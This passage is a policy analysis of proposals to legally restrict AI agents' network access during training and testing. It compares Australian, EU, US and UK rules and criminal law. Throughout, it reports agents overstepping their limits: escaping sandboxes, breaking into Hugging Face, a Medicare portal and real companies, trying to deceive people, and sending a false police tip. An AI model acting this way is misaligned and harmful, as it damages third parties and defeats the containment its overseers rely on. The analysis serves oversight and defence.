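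Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* covered the committee's final report on 24 November. The report's 46 recommendations don't change the law either. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains the ones on frontier developers, which include active monitoring of risks, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and independent evaluation and auditing.

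Evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, as in the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI. The largest developers do most of their training outside Australia, so the committee suggests these developers could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. An institute in Britain or the United States might then inspect them on Australia's behalf, if it had the access and its government agreed.

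The committee also wants to extend "limited-use" protection. If a developer reported that its agent had taken files from a hospital's server, the regulator could not use the information in that report to penalise the developer. It could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on what it found. In October, the committee described this protection for information that companies volunteer, but the final report applies it to information they must provide. This is harder to defend, because a company that is legally obliged to report needs less encouragement. Even so, a company that fears a fine may be slow to decide that something counts as an incident.

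Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October they would welcome laws requiring them to report breaches carried out by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company would support a mandatory framework. A reporting duty matters because companies usually know about an incident before the government does, and often before the victim. But a duty to report would burden a developer much less than a duty to isolate, and companies that support reporting in principle may still disagree about which incidents count.

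### How the instruments compare

The table leaves out Illinois's law, whose audits are still more than a year away.

| Instrument | Training and internal tests | Isolation | Reporting | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Partly; exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market | Not mentioned | Serious incidents | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Yes, throughout a model's life | Sandboxes or an equivalent measure | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission, through the Act |
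| California SB 53, in force | Partly, through internal use | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Partly, as in California | As in California | Within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new oversight office |
| White House accord, voluntary | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | Nobody |
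| US federal bills and drafts | No duty unless enacted | No duty unless enacted | No duty unless enacted | Nobody yet |
| Australian plan, no bill yet | Yes, all stages of development | "Security controls", undefined | "Rapidly", no deadline set | Planned AI safety regulator |

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

Breaking into a computer is already a crime in all these countries, but the main offences depend on what a person intended and knew, so existing law may not be enough.

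In Australia, section 478.1 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, which is data behind an access control system such as a password check. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised.

In the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes the Medicare incident as "unauthorised access" to public and non-public files. Unauthorised access is only part of the offence, which also requires intent and knowledge. OpenAI's staff gave the agent a research task, and their conduct may well have contributed to the access. But OpenAI says the incident was unintentional and that it learned of the breach only in August. If that is right, nobody at the company intended the access in June or knew that it was unauthorised. The agent may have pursued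 the files deliberately, in some sense, but it cannot be a defendant because it is not a person.

The access control requirement might not be met either. Archived copies of the portal suggest that the agent may have used an address that needed no login. If so, even a human who did the same thing might not have committed this offence.

No court has tested these arguments. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but doesn't attribute this to any official. The lack of a prosecution is therefore weak evidence that the access was lawful.

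American law has similar gaps. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Another part of the Act covers reckless damage, but the access that caused the damage must still be intentional, so showing that a developer ignored warnings may not be enough. Victims can sue under the Act, but they too must show that someone violated it.

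American federal courts generally hold a company responsible for these crimes if an employee commits them at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Lawyers call such an employee the company's "agent", but an AI agent is software, and courts have no established way to treat its reasoning as the company's intention.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is even more explicit about the defendant's state of mind. Under section 1, the defendant must intend to gain access to a program or data and know at the time that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers reckless impairment of a computer, but only if the defendant knows the act is unauthorised.

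The tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic show how much intent matters. The testers wanted a model to break into a company's network, but they believed that the company was fictional and the network was their own. The model then broke into a real company. The testers could argue in their defence that they had intended only authorised access.

The legal gap is only partial. If staff see an agent inside someone else's server and deliberately let it continue, prosecutors have much better evidence of knowledge and possibly of intent. American courts also treat people as knowing something if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. A developer that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning about break-ins could be at risk under this principle. Ordinary carelessness, such as failing to test a connection, would not count as knowledge.

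Victims may also sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. These claims are harder when the only loss is money spent on investigators and new passwords, because courts often limit compensation for purely financial harm.

### The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm

Recommendation 8 of the Australian review suggests two ways to close the gap. One is to attach criminal penalties to serious breaches of the new regulations. The other is to create a separate offence that applies when a model engages in "harmful conduct" and the company that developed it has not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, told reporters that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

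Australia and Britain already have offences of this type for bribery. If someone working for a company bribes a foreign official to win business for it, the company is guilty unless it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to show that its directors knew about the bribe.

The AI offence would be a larger change, because it would start from the conduct of a model, whereas the existing offences start from a person who pays a bribe. This would avoid the need to find a human with a guilty mind. But the law would need its own definition of "harmful conduct", because a model cannot commit the crimes that would otherwise define it. California's SB 53 offers a partial answer, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

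It is unclear whether the offence would have covered the Medicare incident. Albanese called the direct implications "minor", and investigators found no sign that the agent had obtained personal details. A court might decide that reading general statistics was not harmful, or it might treat any intrusion into a government system as harmful. Bot Mutiny reports that Albanese did not directly say whether the proposed laws would have applied.

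Liability would also depend on what counts as "reasonable steps". A developer that tested every sandbox, monitored its agents and stopped a run promptly would have a good defence even if an agent escaped through an unknown flaw, while one that restarted a test after its agents had already taken over an internal service would have a weaker defence. As worded, the recommendation makes the failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, so prosecutors might have to prove it. In the bribery offences, the company has to prove that its procedures were adequate. This difference matters because the company holds most of the evidence about its own sandboxes.

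Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Bot Mutiny, wants AI company executives to be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. The "failure to prevent" offence in Recommendation 8 refers to companies, so it would not by itself make executives criminally liable. The government has agreed only to consider options for reform, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over what happened in June.

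### Does any law require adequate safety practices?

ARI claims that no current law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks inherent in frontier AI development". The article making this claim was online by late August 2026, before the White House accord and the Australian plan.

The claim is mostly right about the American state laws. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage risk and to do what they have described, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for the result. New York came closer to setting one. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition. Even the original prohibition applied to release, so it would not have covered a model in training.

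The claim is too strong if it covers all laws. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, including those from development, and to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Commission can fine a company whose measures fall short, even if the company followed its own framework. ARI could reply that the Code lets companies choose what risk is acceptable, and that the exemption for research before a model goes on the market leaves out much of frontier development. The European duty exists, though these are good reasons to call it incomplete.

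The Australian plan could become another exception, because a duty to "identify and manage serious risks" would require adequate practices if the regulator could reject a company's measures as insufficient. If the company only had to publish a framework, the law would be much like California's.

ARI proposes six minimum conditions for a federal law:

- developers must not set the safety standards alone;
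- the standards must be mandatory, and the government must have the final authority over them;
- models must pass a substantive evaluation before they reach the public;
- there must be clear rules for restricting or pausing a model's deployment;
- independent assessors must verify compliance; and
- federal law should override state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

The White House accord plainly fails the second condition. ARI's objection to rules written by developers also applies to Anthropic's draft bill, although lawmakers could strengthen the draft. ARI notes that all three leading developers have published blueprints for federal legislation, and each has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

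However, ARI's conditions mostly concern release. They call for evaluation before a model "reaches the public" and a power to pause deployment. Only the condition on independent assessment, which includes audits of a company's general safety practices, clearly covers the training environment. Congress could meet all six conditions and still let developers train agents on the live internet, unless the standards specifically addressed what a model may contact before release.

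## Should the limits be mandatory?

Many people now want binding safety rules for AI, including some of the companies that would have to obey them. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI was pushing in September for mandatory national requirements. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on 30 November.

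Most of these appeals concern AI safety in general. A mandate on network access would be narrower. It would legally require developers and testers to keep agents off outside systems unless they can justify an exception, and it would penalize those who don't comply. The case for it has five premises, and there are six main arguments against it. Unattributed arguments are the author's analysis.

### Premise 1: training and testing can harm people who never agreed to take part

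Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's July test, and neither did the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, says vulnerable systems are now so easy to find that "an AI system can accidentally discover them". He is quoted in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article on the US congressman's website.

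So far, however, the harm has been limited. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), notes that the incidents AI companies have disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. Website owners already deal with criminals and badly written software every day, and a few stray agents may add little to that work.

But the premise requires only that outsiders suffer some harm, and they have lost passwords, private data and working time. The harm might have been greater without careful strangers, such as the software maintainer who refused malicious code from an agent in July. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare incident minor for personal privacy, but Bot Mutiny reports that he also warned of "more serious implications" in other areas. The next weak system an agent finds could belong to a hospital. The modest harm so far is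 a better argument for limiting a rule's burden than for having no rule.

### Premise 2: the developer does not bear the full cost

Developers don't bear all the harm their agents do. Hugging Face had to contain the July attack and work out what had happened. After the Medicare incident, the Australian prime minister's department carried out a review with five other public bodies. If developers bore all the harm themselves, they would have a strong reason to prevent it and might not need a law.

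Invented numbers can show how this affects a developer's decisions. Suppose a stricter sandbox costs $3 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 15% to 5%. A break-in would cost the developer $20 million and outsiders $30 million.

Benefit to everyone = 0.10 × ($20 million + $30 million) = $5 million

Benefit to the developer = 0.10 × $20 million = $2 million

The sandbox is worth its cost to society, but a developer that considers only its own finances won't build it. If half of all break-ins are never discovered, and the developer pays nothing for those, the developer's benefit from the sandbox falls to $1 million.

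OpenAI could reply that it has paid heavily. According to Information Age, the company said in October that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour. A year at that rate would cost more than US$180 million. Nobody has published a total for the victims' losses, which could well be smaller.

However, OpenAI began to face these costs after linking itself to an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. Other incidents may never be discovered. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed with Australian politicians' suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not reported it. A developer that keeps poor records and never searches them avoids most of the expense, so the present arrangement penalises the companies that search most thoroughly.

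### Premise 3: competition rewards looser limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei should not set the pace, partly because his company is winning the race. But Karpf agrees about the danger, calling unrestrained competition for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

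The best evidence for mandatory limits is that companies that delay risk falling behind their competitors. In November, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. OpenAI says its September pause also put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind.

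Competition can also reward caution. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but considers the standard that Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate". The mechanism works best for practices that job applicants can see, and few applicants will ever learn whether a company's name-lookup server can reach the internet.

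It is unclear how much of an advantage live access gives. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for training, so a rival that kept it might not produce much more skilled agents, but would still save the time and money that isolation takes. A rule that applied to every company would remove most of that advantage, because no company would fall behind its competitors by obeying. The industry would still lose whatever live access is worth.

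### Premise 4: companies can withdraw voluntary limits

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company withdrew this voluntary limit because of the competitive pressure that premise 3 describes.

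ARI says that when the leading developers retreated from their commitments, "no external standard stood in the way". The October restrictions on live access have the same weakness, because OpenAI and Anthropic will each judge for themselves when they have met the conditions they named for restoring access.

Companies also interpret their own rules. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as a "High" risk for hacking, the lower of its two risk levels, when its models attacked Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not count as "Critical", OpenAI had to explain "how this threshold works".

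A company that drops a promise will not necessarily behave worse. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge when it delayed its next model, and Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pre-training will not start before January. Companies can also tighten their limits faster than governments can. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of VandeHei and Allen's column, reports that there were no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. By then, OpenAI had been training its frontier models offline for two months.

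Governments can also weaken their rules, as New York did when it removed a prohibition from the RAISE Act. But a legislature normally has to do so in public, where opponents can argue against the change before it passes, whereas a company can decide privately and announce the result. Amodei now writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He meant a broader package that includes risk assessments, audits and a power to block training, but the same reasoning applies to network access.

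### Premise 5: a binding rule would lower the risk at acceptable cost

OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can train its frontier models without the live internet, but the cost is less certain. SiliconANGLE suggests that the extra computing OpenAI needs for monitoring could eventually raise prices for customers. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's total computing power now goes to improving alignment. Monitoring and alignment both involve much more than network limits, and OpenAI has not published the cost of isolation alone. An air gap would cost considerably more than the isolation OpenAI chose.

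A badly written rule might not lower the risk. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that its test had given the models no direct internet access. The company could have claimed to comply with a law that simply banned internet access for agents in testing, and the attack would still have happened.

This objection defeats the simple rule, but a better law could also require developers to check every service an agent can reach and to stop runs automatically after a serious alert. These duties would have given OpenAI a chance to prevent the July attack, though an agent might still have found an unknown flaw. A mandate would have been more reliable in cases where no agent escaped, such as Anthropic's. If the law had required Anthropic to test the connection in Irregular's environment, the company would probably have found it open before any model used it.

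Whether the cost is acceptable is partly a value judgement. A company that spent a large sum to keep a few strangers from losing their data might consider the money wasted. But those strangers have had no say in the matter, and a law would give them one through their representatives.

### Argument 1 against: the leading developers have already acted

OpenAI trains frontier models offline, Anthropic has suspended live access for internal evaluations, and both have promised to host outside assessors. A law requiring the same things might add paperwork but little safety. Lawmakers could use their limited time on dangers that companies are still ignoring.

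These restrictions bind only the companies that adopted them, and Anthropic's suspension did not cover training. Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Analysts interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a US congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, responded to Amodei's latest essay by writing that laws are better than blog posts.

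The leading developers' progress makes a law less urgent, but if they really do meet the standard already, they would have to change little to comply with one.

### Argument 2 against: a fixed technical rule ages quickly

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of calculations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows how quickly such a threshold can become outdated. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from using more computation to produce each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

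Counting the calculations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs or the calculations used to generate artificial training data. A company could choose the answers that keep its model below the threshold.

Rules about network equipment could become outdated in the same way. Early in 2026, a legislator might reasonably have required agents to download software through an internal package service, but by July OpenAI's agents had used one to reach the internet.

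A law can avoid part of this problem by requiring a result, such as no unauthorised contact with outside systems, and leaving the method to engineers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose which companies to cover based on something like their annual spending on AI research, and would regulate a company's procedures more than the properties of individual models. This approach suits network limits because a sandbox is part of a company's procedures.

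Even a flexible rule needs updating. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology explains that American agencies must normally publish a proposed change to a binding rule, invite comments and give reasons. That takes time, but an agency that could rewrite its standards freely would be open to constant influence from the companies with the most expertise. A legislature therefore has to accept some delay to protect the agency from that influence.

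### Argument 3 against: compliance may breed false confidence

A developer that passes an inspection may stop looking for weaknesses, and the public may assume that its agents are contained. In the safety case for its September training run, OpenAI wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. An official certificate based on the same assumption would have been just as inaccurate, but it would have carried more authority.

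Khan identifies two features of OpenAI's proposal that could have this effect. The annual audit would check only whether a company follows its own framework. A government body would have to evaluate models before release, but it could not block their release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Customers might then trust a model because the law requires an evaluation, even though its evaluation was unfinished.

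Inspectors who run their own connection tests would provide much better evidence than auditors who read policies. The law can also preserve companies' incentive to keep looking for problems. ARI wants developers who comply with federal rules to remain open to lawsuits, so a certified developer could still have to pay for a break-in. These measures would reduce false confidence but not remove it, because even a thorough inspection only shows the system's condition on that day.

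### Argument 4 against: the rule would miss developers abroad and below its threshold

Baker Botts explains that Anthropic's draft federal bill grew out of a framework limited to developers of very large models. To be covered, a developer would also need yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. But an agent that damages a county government's website does the same harm whether its developer earned $600 million or $60 million. Smaller models can cause trouble too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and alter, because these may have few safeguards.

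Another objection to mandatory limits is that they could give foreign developers an advantage. Amodei rejects a complete pause in AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His argument is weaker against a network rule, which would slow American developers much less than a pause would.

Mandatory limits that don't reach every developer would still cover the models most capable of finding new flaws. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies building the most advanced systems. A country can also set conditions for access to its market, as Australia plans to do. Those conditions don't constrain a developer that has no business in Australia, even though its agents can still visit Australian websites.

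### Argument 5 against: costs fall hardest on small laboratories, academics and outside testers

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. He described the expense as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". For a hypothetical requirement that costs every organisation $1 million a year, a company with an income of $10 billion would spend 0.01% of it, and a laboratory with an income of $5 million would spend 20%.

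Khan argues that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" when a startup reaches the frontier. Exemptions based on revenue may not help enough. Lawfare reports that startups dispute that such exemptions spare them higher compliance costs.

Under a strict mandate, university researchers could lose whole lines of work. *OpenWebRL* trained its browsing agent on live websites. The researchers would then have had to build a copy of those sites, get permission from their owners or give up the project.

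Blocking an agent's outbound traffic should cost less than the package Sacks objected to, though. That package includes independent audits and embedded evaluators, which require specialist staff, while blocking traffic requires ordinary software and somebody to maintain it. Governments could also fund a shared offline copy of the web and ready-made sandboxes, so that each laboratory didn't have to build its own.

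Exempting small organisations would spare them the burden of compliance but widen the gaps in coverage, so legislators have to balance the two. Outside testers are the hardest to exempt, because Irregular's mistake let models from several companies reach real organisations, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents open internet access. A fair rule would depend on the agent as well as the organisation running it. A university training a small model to read web pages could face light requirements, while any tester running a frontier model without its cyber filters would need strict isolation.

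### Argument 6 against: agents that will work on the web need experience of it

If agents trained entirely offline make more mistakes on real websites, a mandate could shift harm from training to deployment, when there could be more of it because many more people would be using the agents. A closed test may also miss dangerous abilities, which is a related worry in the dispute over realism in testing.

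Nobody has published the comparison needed to estimate this risk, so neither opponents nor supporters of a mandate can show how large it is. But training on live sites does not automatically teach good behaviour. In May, OpenAI agents with filtered web access used strangers' exposed tokens during training. An agent learns restraint only if the grader detects and penalises such behaviour, which is easier to do on a simulated site.

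The argument is strong against a total ban, but much weaker against a rule that lets agents learn the basics offline and then practise on sites whose owners have agreed.

### What four alternatives would have changed

Instead of regulating network access directly, a government could make developers pay for harm, report incidents, or buy insurance, or it could help website owners defend themselves. The table gives the author's judgement of how each measure would have affected the incidents of 2026.

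| Incident | Liability | Compulsory reporting | Insurance | Stronger websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Possibly prevented | Possibly prevented, if reports had covered the earlier takeover of the package service | Possibly prevented | Probably slowed |
| OpenAI's search agent, September | Little effect | Exposed only | Little effect | Little effect |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | Possibly prevented | Exposed; later cases possibly prevented | Possibly prevented | Mostly prevented, except the malicious package |
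| AISI's tests, July | Little effect | Exposed only | Little effect | Partly prevented |
| Medicare portal, June | Little effect | Exposed sooner | Little effect | Probably prevented |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police, July | Little effect | Exposed only, if the duty covered minor cases | Little effect | Little effect |

### Liability for harm

Liability corrects the calculation in premise 2 by making the developer pay for outsiders' losses as well as its own. It also lets the developer choose the cheapest way to prevent those losses. Liability would matter most when staff already know about a danger. If OpenAI had faced large damages for whatever its agents did next, it might have waited longer before restarting its hacking tests in July.

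Liability is a weaker deterrent when nobody suffers a measurable loss. The September agent used a public chatbot without breaking in, and the Philadelphia police marked the false tip they received as spam. In both cases, a mandate could penalise leaving the connection open, even though a court would have almost nothing to compensate.

OpenAI's proposal includes liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, and Khan regards this as the part that would give the proposal's other duties consequences. But the proposal does not define "severe". If it means mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, liability would cover none of the incidents disclosed so far. Victims also have weak claims under existing law when an agent does something that nobody at the company intended.

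### Compulsory reporting

CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Australia will require companies to report immediately when their models "go rogue". In the United States, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about safety incidents, security breaches and dangerous capabilities.

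Under a reporting duty, the government would have learned weeks earlier that OpenAI's agent had gotten into the Medicare portal. The duty could not have prevented the access, which happened in June, because OpenAI learned of it only in August. Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it had since learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. A legal deadline would make reporting with partial information the normal practice.

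Reports of near misses might prevent later incidents. OpenAI received an alert about the package service on 27 June. If the American bill had been law and its seven-day reporting period had started with that alert, a report would have been due on 4 July, three days before the tests resumed. Officials could have asked whether the new safeguards were good enough, although the reporting duty alone would not have let them stop the tests.

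AISI's experience shows that a warning may not be enough. According to OpenAI, the institute's test started on 25 July. OpenAI had publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack four days earlier, but AISI still gave its agents live internet access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reaches a similar conclusion about laws that make companies publish their safety practices, calling transparency alone "no longer sufficient".

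Deciding what to report could take years. Khan points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money even if a small developer could not pay. It could also prevent incidents, because insurers set conditions. An insurer might refuse to cover a hacking test unless somebody had checked that the sandbox was closed, just as it might refuse to cover a warehouse without sprinklers. That check would probably have found the open connection in Irregular's environment.

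Ordinary liability insurance pays only what a company legally owes. If the law gives victims a weak claim, the insurer has little to lose and little reason to demand expensive safeguards. Insurance therefore works best alongside stronger liability, and does little by itself about harmless or undetected intrusions.

Insurers would also struggle to set a fair price. They normally estimate risk from many past cases, but the public record of agents' incidents is short and incomplete, and each new model may behave differently. An insurer that covered several developers could also face all their claims at once after a mistake like Irregular's. It might respond by charging very high premiums or excluding agents' break-ins from its policies. A mandate would apply whether or not anyone could price the risk.

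### Stronger defences at the websites

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, partly because criminals could deliberately use agents to attack them. He has an interest in shifting responsibility to website owners, but the advice is sensible. He described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", and several of the break-ins during Irregular's tests relied on basic weaknesses, so ordinary security work could have stopped many of these intrusions.

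The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) found that an AI model often failed to make progress in networks divided into sections, and concluded that existing controls still slow AI attacks when organisations use them properly. However, it published this in April, before OpenAI's agents spread quickly through Hugging Face's servers in July.

Defenders also have less time than they used to. In June, ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), from Australia's cyber-intelligence agency and its foreign partners, warned that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that time had fallen from roughly two and a half years to ten hours, according to HeadTopics. Separate guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises boards to accept brief outages more often so that staff can repair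 flaws quickly. A bank can keep people on duty for this, but a small county government may have no one available overnight.

AI can also help defenders. Mozilla reported that Claude Mythos had identified 271 of the vulnerabilities fixed in a single Firefox release. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities protects people against criminals and foreign developers, whom a national rule on training would not stop, so it is worth doing with or without a mandate.

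Relying only on websites' own defenses would make thousands of website owners pay to guard against experiments run by a few companies. It would also fail to protect public services that have to stay open. A police department that accepts anonymous tips online, for example, can't easily block false ones from agents without also turning away some people with real tips.

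## Drafting a binding rule and testing it against the incidents

A police department can't tell whether an anonymous tip came from an AI agent, so a rule to protect the department has to bind the people who run agents. The rule's drafters must decide which people and agents it covers, what it requires, and what happens to those who ignore it.

### Whom the rule binds

American laws on advanced AI have mostly covered only developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also covered suppliers of computing power and auditors, but the governor vetoed it.

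The rule should cover outside evaluators directly, even though a regulator could get to know a handful of companies well if it bound only the largest developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all broke into outside organisations during tests with one small company, Irregular. A rule for developers alone would have reached Irregular only through its customers' contracts.

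Cloud hosts are a harder case because they usually can't tell whether an agent's request to a website is legitimate, though they can disconnect a customer's machines within minutes. Requiring them to check would mean inspecting the traffic of customers who have nothing to do with AI. It makes more sense to require only that hosts keep connection records for a set period and disconnect a run when the regulator orders it.

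The same technical duties should apply to government testers, though they might ask for an exemption because they work for public safety. Agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests tried to deceive real people, and having a government run the tests did not make those people any better off. A fine would only move money from one public budget to another, so a separate agency should instead inspect the tester and publish what it finds.

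### Dividing responsibility between developer and evaluator

Accounts differ about why Irregular's machines were online. OpenAI wrote that the tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular's own review found that the company had "unintentionally" given the models access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. But a person familiar with the matter told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the sandbox had internet access so that evaluators could assess the models' abilities realistically, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Under any of these accounts, each company could easily have assumed that the other was looking after the network.

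A contract between the two companies can settle which of them pays. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* advises companies that buy AI models to ask how these contracts allocate responsibility, liability and indemnification (a promise to cover the other side's losses). But the owner of a hacked website has not signed the contract and probably can't see it. A law could make the companies jointly and severally liable, which means the victim could claim the whole loss from either one and leave them to divide the cost. Each company would then have a reason to check the other's work.

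The law could also divide the work between the evaluator and the developer. The evaluator, which builds the network, would have to state in writing which connections are open, and the developer would still have to run its own connection test. Anthropic has said that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude for an engineering team, but if the law put all the responsibility on the developer, the company that built the network would face few consequences for its mistakes.

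Each company should also have to name the person who reports incidents and the person who can stop a run. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody in the published record who was responsible for reporting incidents. They found someone with authority to widen a model's deployment, but nobody with authority to narrow it.

### What triggers the duty

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, because a developer can estimate how much a model will need before training starts. But it is a poor guide to which agents will bother other people. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false police tip, belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and a threshold aimed at the largest models could easily miss it. European regulators can designate smaller models individually, as CSIS notes, but only after someone notices that a particular model is dangerous.

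A threshold based on measured hacking ability fits break-ins better, but sending a false tip takes no hacking ability. The threshold is also circular, because the developer has to run a hacking test to find out whether the rule requires isolation, and hacking tests led to most of the known break-ins. A rule that depended on the finished model's score would also not apply to models still in development. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a test in January 2026 in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, saved partway through development, broke into a third party's system.

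The third possible trigger is tool use, so the duty would begin as soon as an agent can send anything out of its sandbox. This covers both Haiku 4.5 and the unfinished Opus, but it would also cover a student's program that looks up the weather. That is acceptable if the basic duty is light, for example that the agent must stay out of systems it has no permission to enter, submit nothing false and stop when a site refuses. Strict isolation could then apply only to models above a set level of hacking ability and to any model whose hacking ability nobody has measured.

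### Techniques, results or an approved argument

A prescriptive rule specifies the method, such as a firewall with an allowlist. Inspectors can quickly check whether it is in place, and a small laboratory knows what to install. But a developer can install the right equipment and set it up badly. ComplexDiscovery reports that an overly permissive allowlist let Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fetch the answers to a test from GitHub. A rule that required only an allowlist would have permitted this.

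An outcome-based rule names only the result, such as "no unauthorised outside access". It ages more slowly, but a regulator that looks only at results learns about a bad sandbox after an agent has got out of it. Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance of a serious break-in each year, an invented figure. The chance of five years without one is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so this regulator would more likely than not see a clean record for five years.

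Under another approach, the developer chooses its own method but must persuade the regulator with a safety case before the work starts. This catches some bad plans early, but only if the regulator employs people who can spot their flaws. Otherwise, approval could create the false confidence that opponents of a mandate fear. This approach is probably worth the delay only for the riskiest work, such as hacking tests on capable models without their usual filters.

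### The comparison with biosafety levels

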